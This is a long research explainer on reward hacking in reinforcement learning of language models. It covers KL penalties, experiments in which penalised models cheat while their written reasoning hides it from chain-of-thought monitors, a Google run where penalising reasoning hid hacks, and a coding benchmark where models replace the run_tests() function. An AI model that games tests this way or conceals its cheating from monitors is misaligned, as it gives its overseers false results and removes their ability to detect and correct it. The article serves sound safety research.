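A separate set of runs with the larger Olmo model used β values up to 0.1. The model learned to cheat faster and more consistently when β was lower, which suggests that the penalty slows reward hacking. The researchers also trained the smaller Olmo model with six different prompts at β = 0.02. It learned to cheat with all of them, soonest when the prompt asked it to and latest when the prompt told it not to.

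None of these penalties was likely to prevent cheating altogether. The training algorithm, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO and, like GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of answers. If an exploit scores one standard deviation above an honest failure, the optimal policy at β = 0.02 multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. Even β = 0.1 was too weak to keep the exploit rare in the earlier two-behaviour example. Here the exploits were also more likely from the start, because the prompt described them.

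### Honest reasoning before a cheat

The early sign of trouble came from two runs with the smaller Olmo model, which cheated at similar rates in both. With β = 0.02, the model much more often reasoned through the problem as if to solve it than in the other run, then submitted an exploit anyway, even though the prompt had told it that its reasoning must match its output. With so few runs, Golechha and colleagues did not claim that the penalty had an effect.

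In a June 2026 follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*, UK AISI calls a chain of thought unfaithful when it doesn't match the output, for example when a model cheats without having mentioned cheating. A language model read the transcripts and judged whether the reasoning matched the output. The researchers trained Olmo-32B from three random seeds with and without the KL penalty, keeping everything else the same. With all three seeds, the penalised model learned to cheat and its reasoning was less faithful. The model trained without the penalty also cheated, but it described the cheating in its reasoning.

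The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-32B, an older Alibaba model, from one seed. About 70 percent of its reasoning was unfaithful even without the penalty, and about 100 percent was with it. UK AISI suggests that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems may have made it tend to write honest-sounding reasoning.

A monitor that reads the chain of thought is one of the few ways to catch an agent that cheats but passes all its tests. Such a monitor would have found little evidence of cheating in the penalised Olmo model's chain of thought.

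### A small charge on each word of reasoning

UK AISI's explanation starts from the fact that a KL penalty covers every token the model writes, including its reasoning. In expectation, the penalty is equivalent to an extra reward for each token of

−β·[ln π(token) − ln π_ref(token)]

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. Suppose the trained policy gives the word "override" a probability of 50 percent at some point in its reasoning, and the reference policy gives it 1 percent. The difference is 3.9 nats, so at β = 0.02 the word costs about 0.08 units of reward. Ten such words cost about 0.8.

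Whether training removes those words depends on whether the model needs them to find the exploit. If it does, dropping the description also loses the reward for passing the tests, so the description should survive. If the model can write the exploit without reasoning about it first, the description adds no reward but still increases the KL penalty. The model then does best with reasoning that resembles the reference policy's, which is usually an honest attempt at the problem.

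Even a small KL penalty can determine whether the reasoning is faithful, because the test suite doesn't score the reasoning. In the Olmo runs, the penalty made up only about 2 to 3 percent of the total loss. As the explanation predicts, the KL divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one where the researchers rewarded faithfulness.

UK AISI also considered whether the model had memorised the three exploits, which worked on nearly every problem and so required no thought. Memorisation alone can't explain the Olmo results, because the unpenalised model had the same chance to memorise the exploits and still described its cheating. But one result from March suggests that a model can learn to cheat without mentioning it even when there is no penalty. Because of a configuration mistake, some models trained on synthetic documents about the exploits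 also received the prompt describing them. The runs with synthetic documents had β fixed at 0, so there was no KL penalty, yet Olmo-32B cheated without mentioning it, according to a simple keyword search. Extra familiarity with the exploits may have been enough to cause this.

### When describing the exploit is cheaper

It's less clear that a KL penalty must push towards silence. Imagine a reference policy that describes the exploit in 1 percent of its transcripts and then uses it half the time. After honest reasoning, it uses the exploit only once in 100,000 times. A policy that always cheats could do so in either of two ways:

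| Behaviour | KL from the reasoning (nats) | KL from the code (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the exploit, then uses it | 4.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Reasons honestly, then uses the exploit | 0.01 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Leaving the exploit out of the reasoning lowers the KL penalty on the reasoning by 4.6 nats but raises the penalty on the code by 10.8 nats, because the reference policy is much less likely to write an exploit that the reasoning has not planned. The reward depends only on the code, so the optimal policy would describe its exploits as often as the reference policy does when it cheats, or 99.8 percent of the time in this example. By this calculation, the penalty should have kept the reasoning faithful.

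This can be reconciled with the experiments if Olmo did not need to plan its exploits. The prompt had already spelled them out, so the untrained model may have been reasonably likely to write one after ordinary reasoning. In that case, Olmo would incur a smaller KL penalty by leaving the exploit out of its reasoning.

The form of the penalty may also matter. GRPO code usually adds a separate KL term for each token to the loss and treats the preceding text as fixed. The update then pulls a sentence about the exploit back towards the reference policy, without crediting that sentence for making the later code more likely under the reference policy. UK AISI says its penalty works as in GRPO. Ziegler and colleagues instead subtracted the penalty from the reward, so an early token can receive credit for reducing the penalty on later tokens. If the missing credit causes much of the problem, moving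 the penalty into the reward would reduce it, and the experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

### Changing what the penalty covers

When the researchers removed the penalty from the reasoning but kept it on the answer, the rate of unfaithful reasoning roughly halved, to about 50 percent. This supports their explanation, but the explanation does not easily account for the remaining cases, because the reasoning was faithful when there was no penalty at all. Some of these cases could be the opposite mismatch, where the reasoning describes an exploit but the penalty on the code steers the model back to an ordinary program. UK AISI's definition counts those as unfaithful too.

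Rewarding faithfulness worked better. The researchers kept the full KL penalty and deducted 0.5 points whenever the judge found a mismatch. A successful exploit earned 4 points. Nearly all the reasoning became faithful. The model still cheated, but its reasoning disclosed the cheating first, which would at least let a monitor catch it.

That figure probably overstates how well the method worked, though. The same judge supplied the deduction and measured the result, so the model had trained directly on the score that the researchers reported. Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool a much larger judge when their reward came from a smaller one. UK AISI itself raises the possibility of such over-optimisation and is unsure whether training on faithfulness would make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. The higher KL on the reasoning tokens shows that the reasoning changed, but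 only an independent judge could confirm by how much.

Both models with faithful reasoning, one trained without a KL penalty and the other with the penalty and a reward for faithfulness, showed misalignment at about three times the rate of the model that cheated silently. Since the second model still had the penalty, weaker regularisation can't fully explain the difference. UK AISI suggests that a model which reasons openly about breaking the rules may learn the misbehaviour more deeply, while a silent model has only memorised a trick. If so, developers may have to choose between a cheating model that is easier to monitor and one whose cheating spreads less to other behaviour.

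The difference may be smaller in other models. In the March study, the smaller Olmo model averaged 4.0 percent on six misalignment tests without the penalty and 4.3 percent with a β of 0.02, even though the penalty had made its reasoning much less faithful. Rates were generally low. The larger Olmo model averaged 6.4 percent without the penalty, mostly because of one test in which it framed a colleague 27 percent of the time.

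### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. They give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

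During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as much at the end as at the start.

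These figures imply that the penalty hid some hacks and prevented few, if any. If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have seen the count fall by more than half and might have concluded that the problem was going away.

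Google's penalty applied to talking about shortcuts, whereas a KL penalty applies to any reasoning that the reference policy would be unlikely to write. But both put pressure on the reasoning while the reward for the answer still favoured the exploit. UK AISI describes this kind of conflict using a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which splits the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. The two parts conflict when a chain of thought that scores well can't describe the thinking needed to produce a high-scoring output. UK AISI adds that a KL penalty can create such a conflict even when nobody has deliberately rewarded or punished any reasoning.

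### Tokens on which an answer depends

A penalty that discourages talk of cheating can also discourage legitimate discoveries. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) showed this with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that learned to add numbers step by step. They first trained it on numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

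The model's mistakes mostly came from a few "critical tokens". For example, when copying an eight-digit number, it might close the bracket after the seventh digit, as it had always done before, instead of writing a comma and continuing. Once it made that mistake, the final answer was wrong. The original model was noticeably less certain about these tokens than about the rest of its output.

With the ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at a critical token rose during training but often fell back to its starting value. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by the reference policy's certainty, raised to a high power. With their exponent of 150, a certainty of 0.87 gives a weight of less than one in a billion, so the penalty almost disappears where the reference policy is uncertain. The model then learned eight-digit addition significantly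 better and kept the correct choices. Exponents from 10 to 500 helped, although the margins of error were wide.

UK AISI cites this work as showing that a KL term contributing as little as 1 percent of the loss can restrict exploration. The paper reports the penalty as coefficients of 5 and 10, not as a share of the loss, and these look large next to a maximum reward of 1. Taken at face value, a β of 5 would let the optimal policy raise the odds of a correct answer by a factor of only 1.22, though this comparison is rough because training code differs in how it adds up the penalty. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty can hold back the few choices on which success depends, but not that a very weak penalty can.

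The modified penalty might not be a good choice for an agent that can find exploits. It helps a model explore, but that exploration can lead to exploits as well as real solutions. The reference policy may be uncertain at the very token where a program could become either a real solution or a cheat, and the modification would remove the restraint there.

### How far the result applies

The three planted exploits were easy and worked on every problem. UK AISI expects the mismatch to disappear when a model has to reason its way to an exploit, because the reward for passing the tests would then preserve that reasoning. It cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that models have more trouble evading a monitor when a task requires them to reason in writing. The researchers did not test this by training a model on harder exploits.

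More capable models may also need less written reasoning to find exploits. When UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known exploits, the models could almost always come up with the exploits without a chain of thought. Models with safety training would usually not cheat on such tasks, but exploits more complex than the three in the experiment could also go unmentioned in a model's reasoning.

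Unlike the other models, the gpt-oss models wrote two separate reasoning traces in a row after training and described the exploit in one of them. UK AISI attributes this to OpenAI's earlier training of those models. The clearest evidence for the effect therefore comes from Olmo, with weaker support from a single Qwen run. A monitor that read only one of the two gpt-oss traces could also have missed the cheating in those models.

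Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether their training creates the same pressure. UK AISI writes that most open recipes, including those for DeepSeek and Kimi models, contain a per-token KL penalty or an equivalent, but Lambert reports that the recipe for Kimi K3 dropped the penalty against a reference policy. The two accounts may refer to different versions, or UK AISI may be counting methods such as on-policy distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's probabilities on text the model itself wrote. Such distillation also rewards reasoning for sounding like another policy's. UK AISI argues that companies that say they don't optimise their models' chains of thought should disclose any such indirect pressure.

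The shortage of honest solutions limits what the experiments can show about preventing cheating. Cheating and honest success earn the same reward, so the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy. If the reference policy cheats on 1 percent of attempts at a problem and solves it honestly on 0.1 percent, about 91 percent of the optimal policy's passing answers are cheats. If the reference policy cheats just as often but solves the problem honestly on 30 percent of attempts, only about 3 percent are cheats. The same penalty might have preserved much honest work on problems that the models could sometimes solve, but UK AISI had filtered those problems out.

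## A model small enough to compute exactly

Researchers disagree about where a trained model's cheating comes from. Some think the model inherits it from the reference policy, which already writes wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and that training makes accepted answers of every kind more common. Others think training amplifies cheating, so that wrong answers make up a growing share of accepted answers. A KL penalty could help against an exploit that training would amplify, but it can't remove one that the reference policy already uses.

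In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examined the dispute with a network so small that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. Both outcomes occurred, depending on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer and how large the training steps were.

### Evidence for inheritance

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered the main hypotheses, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 basic Python problems. Some runs earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per problem. Others earned it for passing a different set of about a hundred. Some wrong programs passed the original tests, and the same ones passed every time.

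In the runs with the original tests, programs that failed the larger set made up 14.5 percent of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. Longer runs with two other small models showed no growth either, although one of those comparisons could easily have missed a rise of four points. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang looked at 11 cases in which a particular wrong output kept earning reward. In 9 of them, that output was at least as common before training as after it among programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Sampling 16 answers per problem before training predicted fairly well which problems would reward wrong programs.

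These runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain why the share stayed flat. The programs counted as wrong were ordinary buggy attempts with no sign of deliberate test-gaming, and only about half were clearly wrong once Zhang allowed for defects in the larger test set. The study is therefore good evidence about bugs that weak tests miss, but much weaker evidence about exploits such as rewriting the tests.

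Experiments with random verifier errors support the same conclusion. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. Reversing the results for 20 percent of the groups left an 8-billion-parameter model within about 1 point of one trained on clean results, though the margin of error at that rate allows a loss of nearly 3 points. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that random errors slow learning without changing its final outcome, provided the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. But Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so the model had no consistently rewarded wrong answer to exploit.

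### Evidence for amplification

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle and let them edit both the solution file and the test file. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the target number or making the test accept anything. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2 percent of them without being asked to. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated before reinforcement learning. Afterward, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96 percent of its answers and had become worse at solving the puzzles honestly.

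The starting model mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and when they removed the cheating examples from the data, the Qwen model hardly cheated. One Llama model hardly cheated even with the examples. Still, a rise in cheating from almost zero to 96 percent is hard to describe as behavior inherited from the starting model. The training settings they list include no KL coefficient, so the experiment can't show what a KL penalty would have done.

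In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on logic puzzles in which the model has to find a rule, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". One copy was trained with a lax verifier, which checked only whether an answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name would pass. The other was trained with a strict verifier, which renamed the trains first, so a list would fail but a correct rule would still pass. The first copy's scores on the two checks separated at around step 250 and were about 3.5 points apart, out of 10, by step 500. The second copy's scores did not separate.

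This is strong evidence that a lax verifier can teach the shortcut. Helff and colleagues also claim that only models trained by reinforcement learning against verifiers take the shortcut, but their data support this less well. Several models trained that way never took it, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its GPT models. A closer comparison, within the Olmo family, does support the claim. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never took the shortcut, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took it on 13 of 1,000 puzzles. In paired comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the models with more reinforcement learning also cheated more.

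The type of verifier error also matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it before mostly correct working, and their accuracy rose, but less than with an error-free verifier. When the word was "python", they wrote code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Phrases that were rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers became even rarer and did no damage.

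### Why equally rewarded answers keep their odds

The formula for the optimal penalised policy favours the inheritance account. For any two answers a and b, it gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

A verifier that accepts both answers gives them the same reward. The exponential is then 1, so the odds between them are the same as under the reference policy. The policy produces more accepted answers, in the same proportions as before, which Li and colleagues call filtering.

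Suppose the reference policy gives the right answer with probability 0.40 and, with probability 0.10, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The verifier rejects all its other answers. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of each accepted answer by exp(2), about 7.4, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Answer | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Limit as β approaches zero |
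|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Wrong but accepted | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Rejected | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 |

Training nearly doubles the share of attempts that are cheats, so a researcher who counts cheats per attempt would report that training amplified them. But cheats remain one fifth of accepted answers at every β, and a researcher who used that measure would report that the model inherited them.

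Pooling results across prompts can also make filtering look like amplification. For example, the reference policy might pass an easy prompt 90 percent of the time, with a tenth of those passes being cheats, and a hard prompt 10 percent of the time, with half being cheats. Across both prompts, 14 percent of passing answers are cheats. Once training has pushed both pass rates close to 100 percent, that share rises to 30 percent, even though the share on each prompt hasn't changed. Li and colleagues found that filtering alone would raise the combined share by about 6 percentage points in their experiment, so they measured the share on each prompt and then averaged.

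However, filtering can't explain everything in the amplification studies. At the optimum, a right answer that the verifier accepts is at least as common as it was under the reference policy. The Qwen model in *Countdown-Code* shifted from honest solutions to cheating during training, so its training must have done something other than filter.

### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues studied reward hacking in a transformer with 101,706 parameters. Its prompts were the 64 multiplication problems formed from two digits between 2 and 9, and its possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. With so few possibilities, the researchers could compute the whole policy at every step instead of estimating cheating rates from samples.

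For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right product and one of the 99 possible wrong answers. In one version of the experiment, this wrong answer was different for every prompt. In another, it was the same for all 64 prompts (97, for example), and in intermediate versions it was shared within blocks of 2 to 32 prompts. The verifier accepted the same number of wrong answers in every version, so an audit that counted its errors would have rated all versions equally.

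Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the network to answer some prompts well and to get others right only rarely, and assigned 3 percent of the training target to the accepted wrong strings. This network, the reference policy, was right 44 percent of the time. Its hack fraction, the average share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 0.128. They then trained it for 400 steps without a KL penalty, using ten random seeds. Filtering would have left the hack fraction at 0.128.

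When each wrong string worked on only one prompt, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97 percent. When one string worked everywhere, the hack fraction averaged 0.160 and accuracy reached only 84 percent. The difference between these two extremes is much clearer than the increase from 0.128 to 0.160. That increase is not convincing by itself because the standard error was 0.05, half of the ten runs finished below 0.128, and a single run at 0.56 pulled up the average.

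### How one prompt changes the answers to another

Because all prompts share the network's parameters, an update that makes 97 more likely on one prompt usually makes it a little more likely on others too. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the prompt's pass rate. If the pass rate is one half, writing 97 has an advantage of +0.5 where the verifier accepts it and −0.5 where it doesn't.

Suppose the pass rate is 0.5, the network writes 97 equally often on all 64 prompts, and updates carry over equally between them. If only one prompt accepts 97, the combined push is 0.5 − 63 × 0.5 = −31, so 97 becomes rarer even on the prompt that rewards it. If 48 prompts accept it, the push is 48 × 0.5 − 16 × 0.5 = +16, and 97 becomes more common. In this simplified case, an exploit becomes more common when the share of prompts that accept it exceeds the pass rate, so the threshold rises as training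 raises the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.9, the push for 48 accepting prompts is 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6, so the same exploit can become more common early in training and rarer later.

To test whether the extra cheating with the universal string came from prompts sharing one transformer, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy, starting from the same parameters. The number of prompts that accepted a string then made almost no difference. Even when all prompts accepted the same string, the copies' hack fraction fell by 0.09 and their accuracy reached 96 percent. Sharing therefore caused the extra cheating.

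Sharing contributed less to the fall in the hack fraction when only one prompt accepted the string, since the separate copies also ended with a very low fraction in that case. Plain gradient training tends to favour whichever accepted answer is already more common, because the policy produces it more often and so reinforces it more. On most prompts that was the right answer. Compared with the separate copies, sharing cut the typical odds of the wrong answer against the right one by a factor of about 2.7 when one prompt accepted the string, and raised them about eightfold when all of them did.

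The simplified rule also assumes that the network writes the wrong string equally often on every prompt. In the main experiment, a string that the verifier accepted on only one prompt was about six times as common on that prompt as on the others, which weakened the push against it from the other prompts. A repeat of the test therefore used a starting network that wrote one shared string about equally often on every prompt, and varied only the prompts on which the verifier accepted it. The shared network now suppressed the string clearly more than a policy with separate parameters did, even when the verifier accepted it on half the prompts.

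A refined rule weights each prompt by how often the network writes the string in response to it and how strongly the prompts are linked, but it is still only a rough guide. It predicted the direction of other prompts' influence for 93 percent of averages over prompts but only 70 percent of individual prompts, and the effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

Repairing the same number of errors in a verifier can improve accuracy by different amounts, depending on which errors are removed. Li and colleagues built a verifier that accepted one wrong answer on every prompt and another wrong answer specific to each prompt, then removed one kind or the other. Either repair eliminated 64 errors. Removing the universal answer led to accuracy 8 points higher than removing the prompt-specific ones, and 38 points higher when the training steps were three times as large.

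### The effect of step size

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, determined whether cheating rose or fell overall. These are the average changes in the hack fraction with Adam, a standard optimiser:

| Learning rate | One prompt accepts each wrong string | All prompts accept the same string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
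| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The universal string did better than the scattered ones at every rate in the table, but both declined at the lowest rate and both spread at the highest. The researchers used a rate of 0.001 for the main results because it was the smallest that brought the verifier's reward within 0.001 of its maximum. With the universal string, the three higher rates all earned almost full reward, so a developer watching only the reward could not have distinguished a run where about a sixth of accepted answers were wrong from one where nearly all were.

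Other training methods gave a clearer rise. With GRPO, the hack fraction for the universal string increased by 0.66. With plain gradient steps, it reached 1 and the network stopped giving right answers. These results make the evidence that widely accepted exploits spread much stronger than the headline figure of 0.160 alone.

### When staying close to the reference hurts

Li and colleagues then added the KL penalty to the runs in which each wrong string worked on one prompt. Without the penalty, training cut the hack fraction by 0.104 and reached an accuracy of 0.978. Raising β to 0.3 prevented this improvement. The hack fraction no longer changed, as the formula predicts, and accuracy dropped to 0.821.

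The formula also accounts for the size of the loss. If the reference policy had matched its training target exactly, the optimal policy at β = 0.3 would be right about 82 percent of the time. About 11 percent of its answers would be the accepted wrong string, and about 7 percent would be answers the verifier rejects. So more than half of the lost accuracy comes from keeping the old proportion of cheats among accepted answers, and the rest comes from the penalty's ordinary effect of holding back improvement.

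For a universal exploit at a learning rate of 0.003, the same formula predicts that the penalty would help a lot. Unpenalised training raised the hack fraction to about 0.73, whereas a policy at the penalised optimum would keep it near 0.13. Whether the penalty helps or hurts depends on whether the reference policy's mixture of right and wrong accepted answers is better or worse than the one training would otherwise reach. It doesn't help if the reference policy's accepted answers are already mostly cheats, as they probably were in the UK AISI experiments, where the models had almost no honest way to earn reward.

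Choosing between these cases requires information that the verifier doesn't have. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method relying only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer right answers. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, one right and one wrong. If the right one were wrong and the wrong one right, every reward, gradient and training log would be the same. A method that made the wrong answer rarer in the first case would therefore make the right answer rarer in the second. The proof covers KL penalties, which use only the reference policy's probabilities and the verifier's reward. A particular β may work well on a particular task, but the training record isn't enough to establish that it will.

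### How far the small model can be trusted

The experiment with separate copies is convincing for this network because it changes only whether prompts share parameters. Applying the result to language models is more speculative. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because their exploits worked on different numbers of problems. A particular buggy program passes the tests for one problem, while rewriting the test file works on all of them. They have not measured this hypothesized effect in a language model.

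These results only partly match those studies. The small network suppressed errors accepted on few prompts, but Zhang found that such errors held steady. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted the chosen phrase on every prompt, so no prompt lowered its probability, yet rare phrases linked to wrong answers still faded. This may be because their models learned from four sampled answers per question and seldom tried those phrases. The main multiplication runs count every possible answer at every step, so they cannot miss an exploit. The GRPO runs used samples, but the exploit was already common enough to appear in them.

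What counts as the same exploit is also less clear in a language model. In the multiplication task, prompts share an error only if they accept the same two digits. A language model that lists eastbound trains by name writes a different list for every puzzle, but it may well use the same parameters each time. Li and colleagues argue that what matters is how the network computes an answer, so comparing the text of wrong answers could miss a shared strategy. They also planted the wrong answers through supervised training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model discovers an exploit it has never used.

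To test the hypothesis on a language model, researchers would measure how strongly an update on one prompt changes the accepted wrong answers on others, then check whether those measurements predict which errors spread. Li and colleagues suggest starting with the answers that Zhang released.

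## Guards that change the reward, the data or the update

Many teams that train reasoning models have stopped using a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an influential argument for dropping it. A limit on drift suits a chatbot, because its developers want to adjust its behaviour without changing the model much. But a model that learns to write long chains of thought can move far from its starting policy, so *DAPO* argues that the limit is unnecessary. UK AISI used the same method for its cheating experiments but put the penalty back.

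They also avoided reward models, which are prone to reward hacking. Their reward is 1 for an answer that matches the known solution and −1 for any other. They rewrote their mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer, which a program can read reliably. Such an exact rule leaves little to exploit, but few tasks allow one. Test suites are also fixed rules, but coding agents regularly find ways to pass them without solving the task.

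*DAPO* omits the KL penalty but doesn't test that change separately. The method raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 50, but the paper attributes that gain to five other changes. A large drift in the model during training suggests that a penalty would have made a difference, but not that removing it is safe.

### Which recipes keep the penalty

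Published recipes differ on whether to include the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the recipes that drop it and Kimi K2 among those that keep it. Lambert reports that the later recipe for Kimi K3 dropped it.

Some of the reasons for dropping the penalty are practical. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained on two H100 processors, which couldn't hold both the reference model and the model in training. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also mentions the memory saved and, like Lambert, treats the penalty as unnecessary when a program can check the answers. However, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's recipe for very long training runs, keeps the penalty to maintain stability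 and variety and to limit overfitting to spurious rewards.

Most of the evidence against dropping the penalty concerns training collapse, in which the measured reward itself falls. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models to answer spatial questions about videos. Training collapsed easily without a penalty, and a β of 0.0001 prevented this. But a β that small is far too weak to outweigh the reward from an exploit, and their models still hacked the reward. Some answers had the required tags with nothing between them. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded its answers with more tags.

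*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end. But that term measured drift from the policy that had generated the latest batch, so it was closer to a trust region than to a penalty against a fixed reference.

In other experiments, weak penalties did not prevent collapse. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a model trained on number puzzles with a β of 0.001 lost all its reward around step 900. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), where the training data came from out-of-date copies of the policy, the same β failed to prevent collapse and also lowered the best accuracy. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that the penalty had no noticeable effect on training.

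*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to reward hacking, because its models were rewarded for their own confidence rather than for correct programs. Their answers got shorter during training, and a KL penalty with a β of 0.005 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. *ARMOR* (2026) offers an explanation based on runs that continued into over-optimisation. A weak penalty let the model concentrate on a few shortcuts that the reference policy already used, because dropping the other behaviours added little divergence. At a β of 1, the penalty kept the model stable but stopped it from improving.

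### A coding benchmark with one loophole

The alternatives to a drift penalty are easiest to compare in *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda. They trained Qwen3-4B, with its written reasoning switched off, on 992 programming problems from LeetCode. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. If the model's program defined its own `run_tests()`, that function replaced the real tests. Passing earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned 0.5.

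Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09 percent of its answers. Every unguarded run learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, the models cheated in 79 percent of evaluation cases, and in another 14 percent they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Some of the replacement functions were empty, some printed results without checking them, and some checked for the model's own wrong answers. The evaluation used different function names, so the models hadn't just memorised a name. The exploit works on every problem, so its spread is consistent with Li and colleagues' results for universal exploits.

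The researchers compared three kinds of guard. A penalty subtracts 3 points from the reward for any answer that a monitor flags as cheating. Screening removes flagged answers from the update. Inoculation prompting asks the model to cheat during training and drops the request afterwards, in the hope that the model will cheat only when asked.

The researchers began with a perfect monitor, which could check each program against the real tests. The rate of cheating stayed near zero with the penalty and was 0.9 percent with screening. Models trained with either guard solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Screening probably did slightly worse because it removed only the answers in which cheating succeeded. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the data, and the model replaced the tests more and more often.

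### When the monitor makes mistakes

A developer with a perfect monitor could repair the reward, so the results for imperfect monitors matter more. The researchers simulated a monitor with 90 percent accuracy by reversing some of the perfect monitor's labels. The agent learned to cheat in one of the three penalised runs, and the average rate of cheating was 15 percent. Cheating earned 0.5 points when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when the monitor missed it, for an average of 0.8. An incorrect honest answer usually earned 0.5, so training still favoured cheating over answering incorrectly.

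The penalty's success therefore depends on how often the model can solve the problem. Suppose the monitor is right about a fraction a of all answers, its mistakes are random, and the model's honest attempts succeed with probability s. The average rewards are

Cheating: 3.5 − 3a

Trying honestly: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

Honest work earns more than cheating only if s, the model's rate of solving the problem honestly, is greater than 2(1 − a), where a is the monitor's accuracy. The model must therefore succeed more than 20 percent of the time with a 90 percent accurate monitor, and more than 60 percent of the time with a 70 percent accurate one. The average success rate at the start of training was roughly 20 percent. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4 points, which would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1 at 90 percent accuracy. But a larger penalty also does more damage when the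 monitor flags honest work.

Real monitors don't make random mistakes. One such monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was only 80 percent accurate during training, yet none of the three runs that used it with a penalty learned to cheat. Another was Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge. Its accuracy fell to about 50 percent, but it still caught 85 to 95 percent of the cheats. Using it with a penalty gave some protection, though the models learned less about programming. Two of three runs cheated when it was used for screening.

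With equally accurate monitors, screening left the models about 2.3 percentage points better at programming than the penalty did. But cheating rose above 20 percent in four of the screening runs, compared with one of the penalty runs. When a monitor removes most of a batch, the few cheats it misses can make up most of what remains.

With inoculation prompting, some models rarely cheated once the researchers removed the request to cheat, while others cheated almost all the time. The prompt that worked best described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced programming performance the most. A precise request may help because the model can associate the exploit with that request instead of with programming in general. The method worked better on Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, where two Qwen models cheated on nearly every training problem but almost never after the request was removed.

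### Ten runs instead of three

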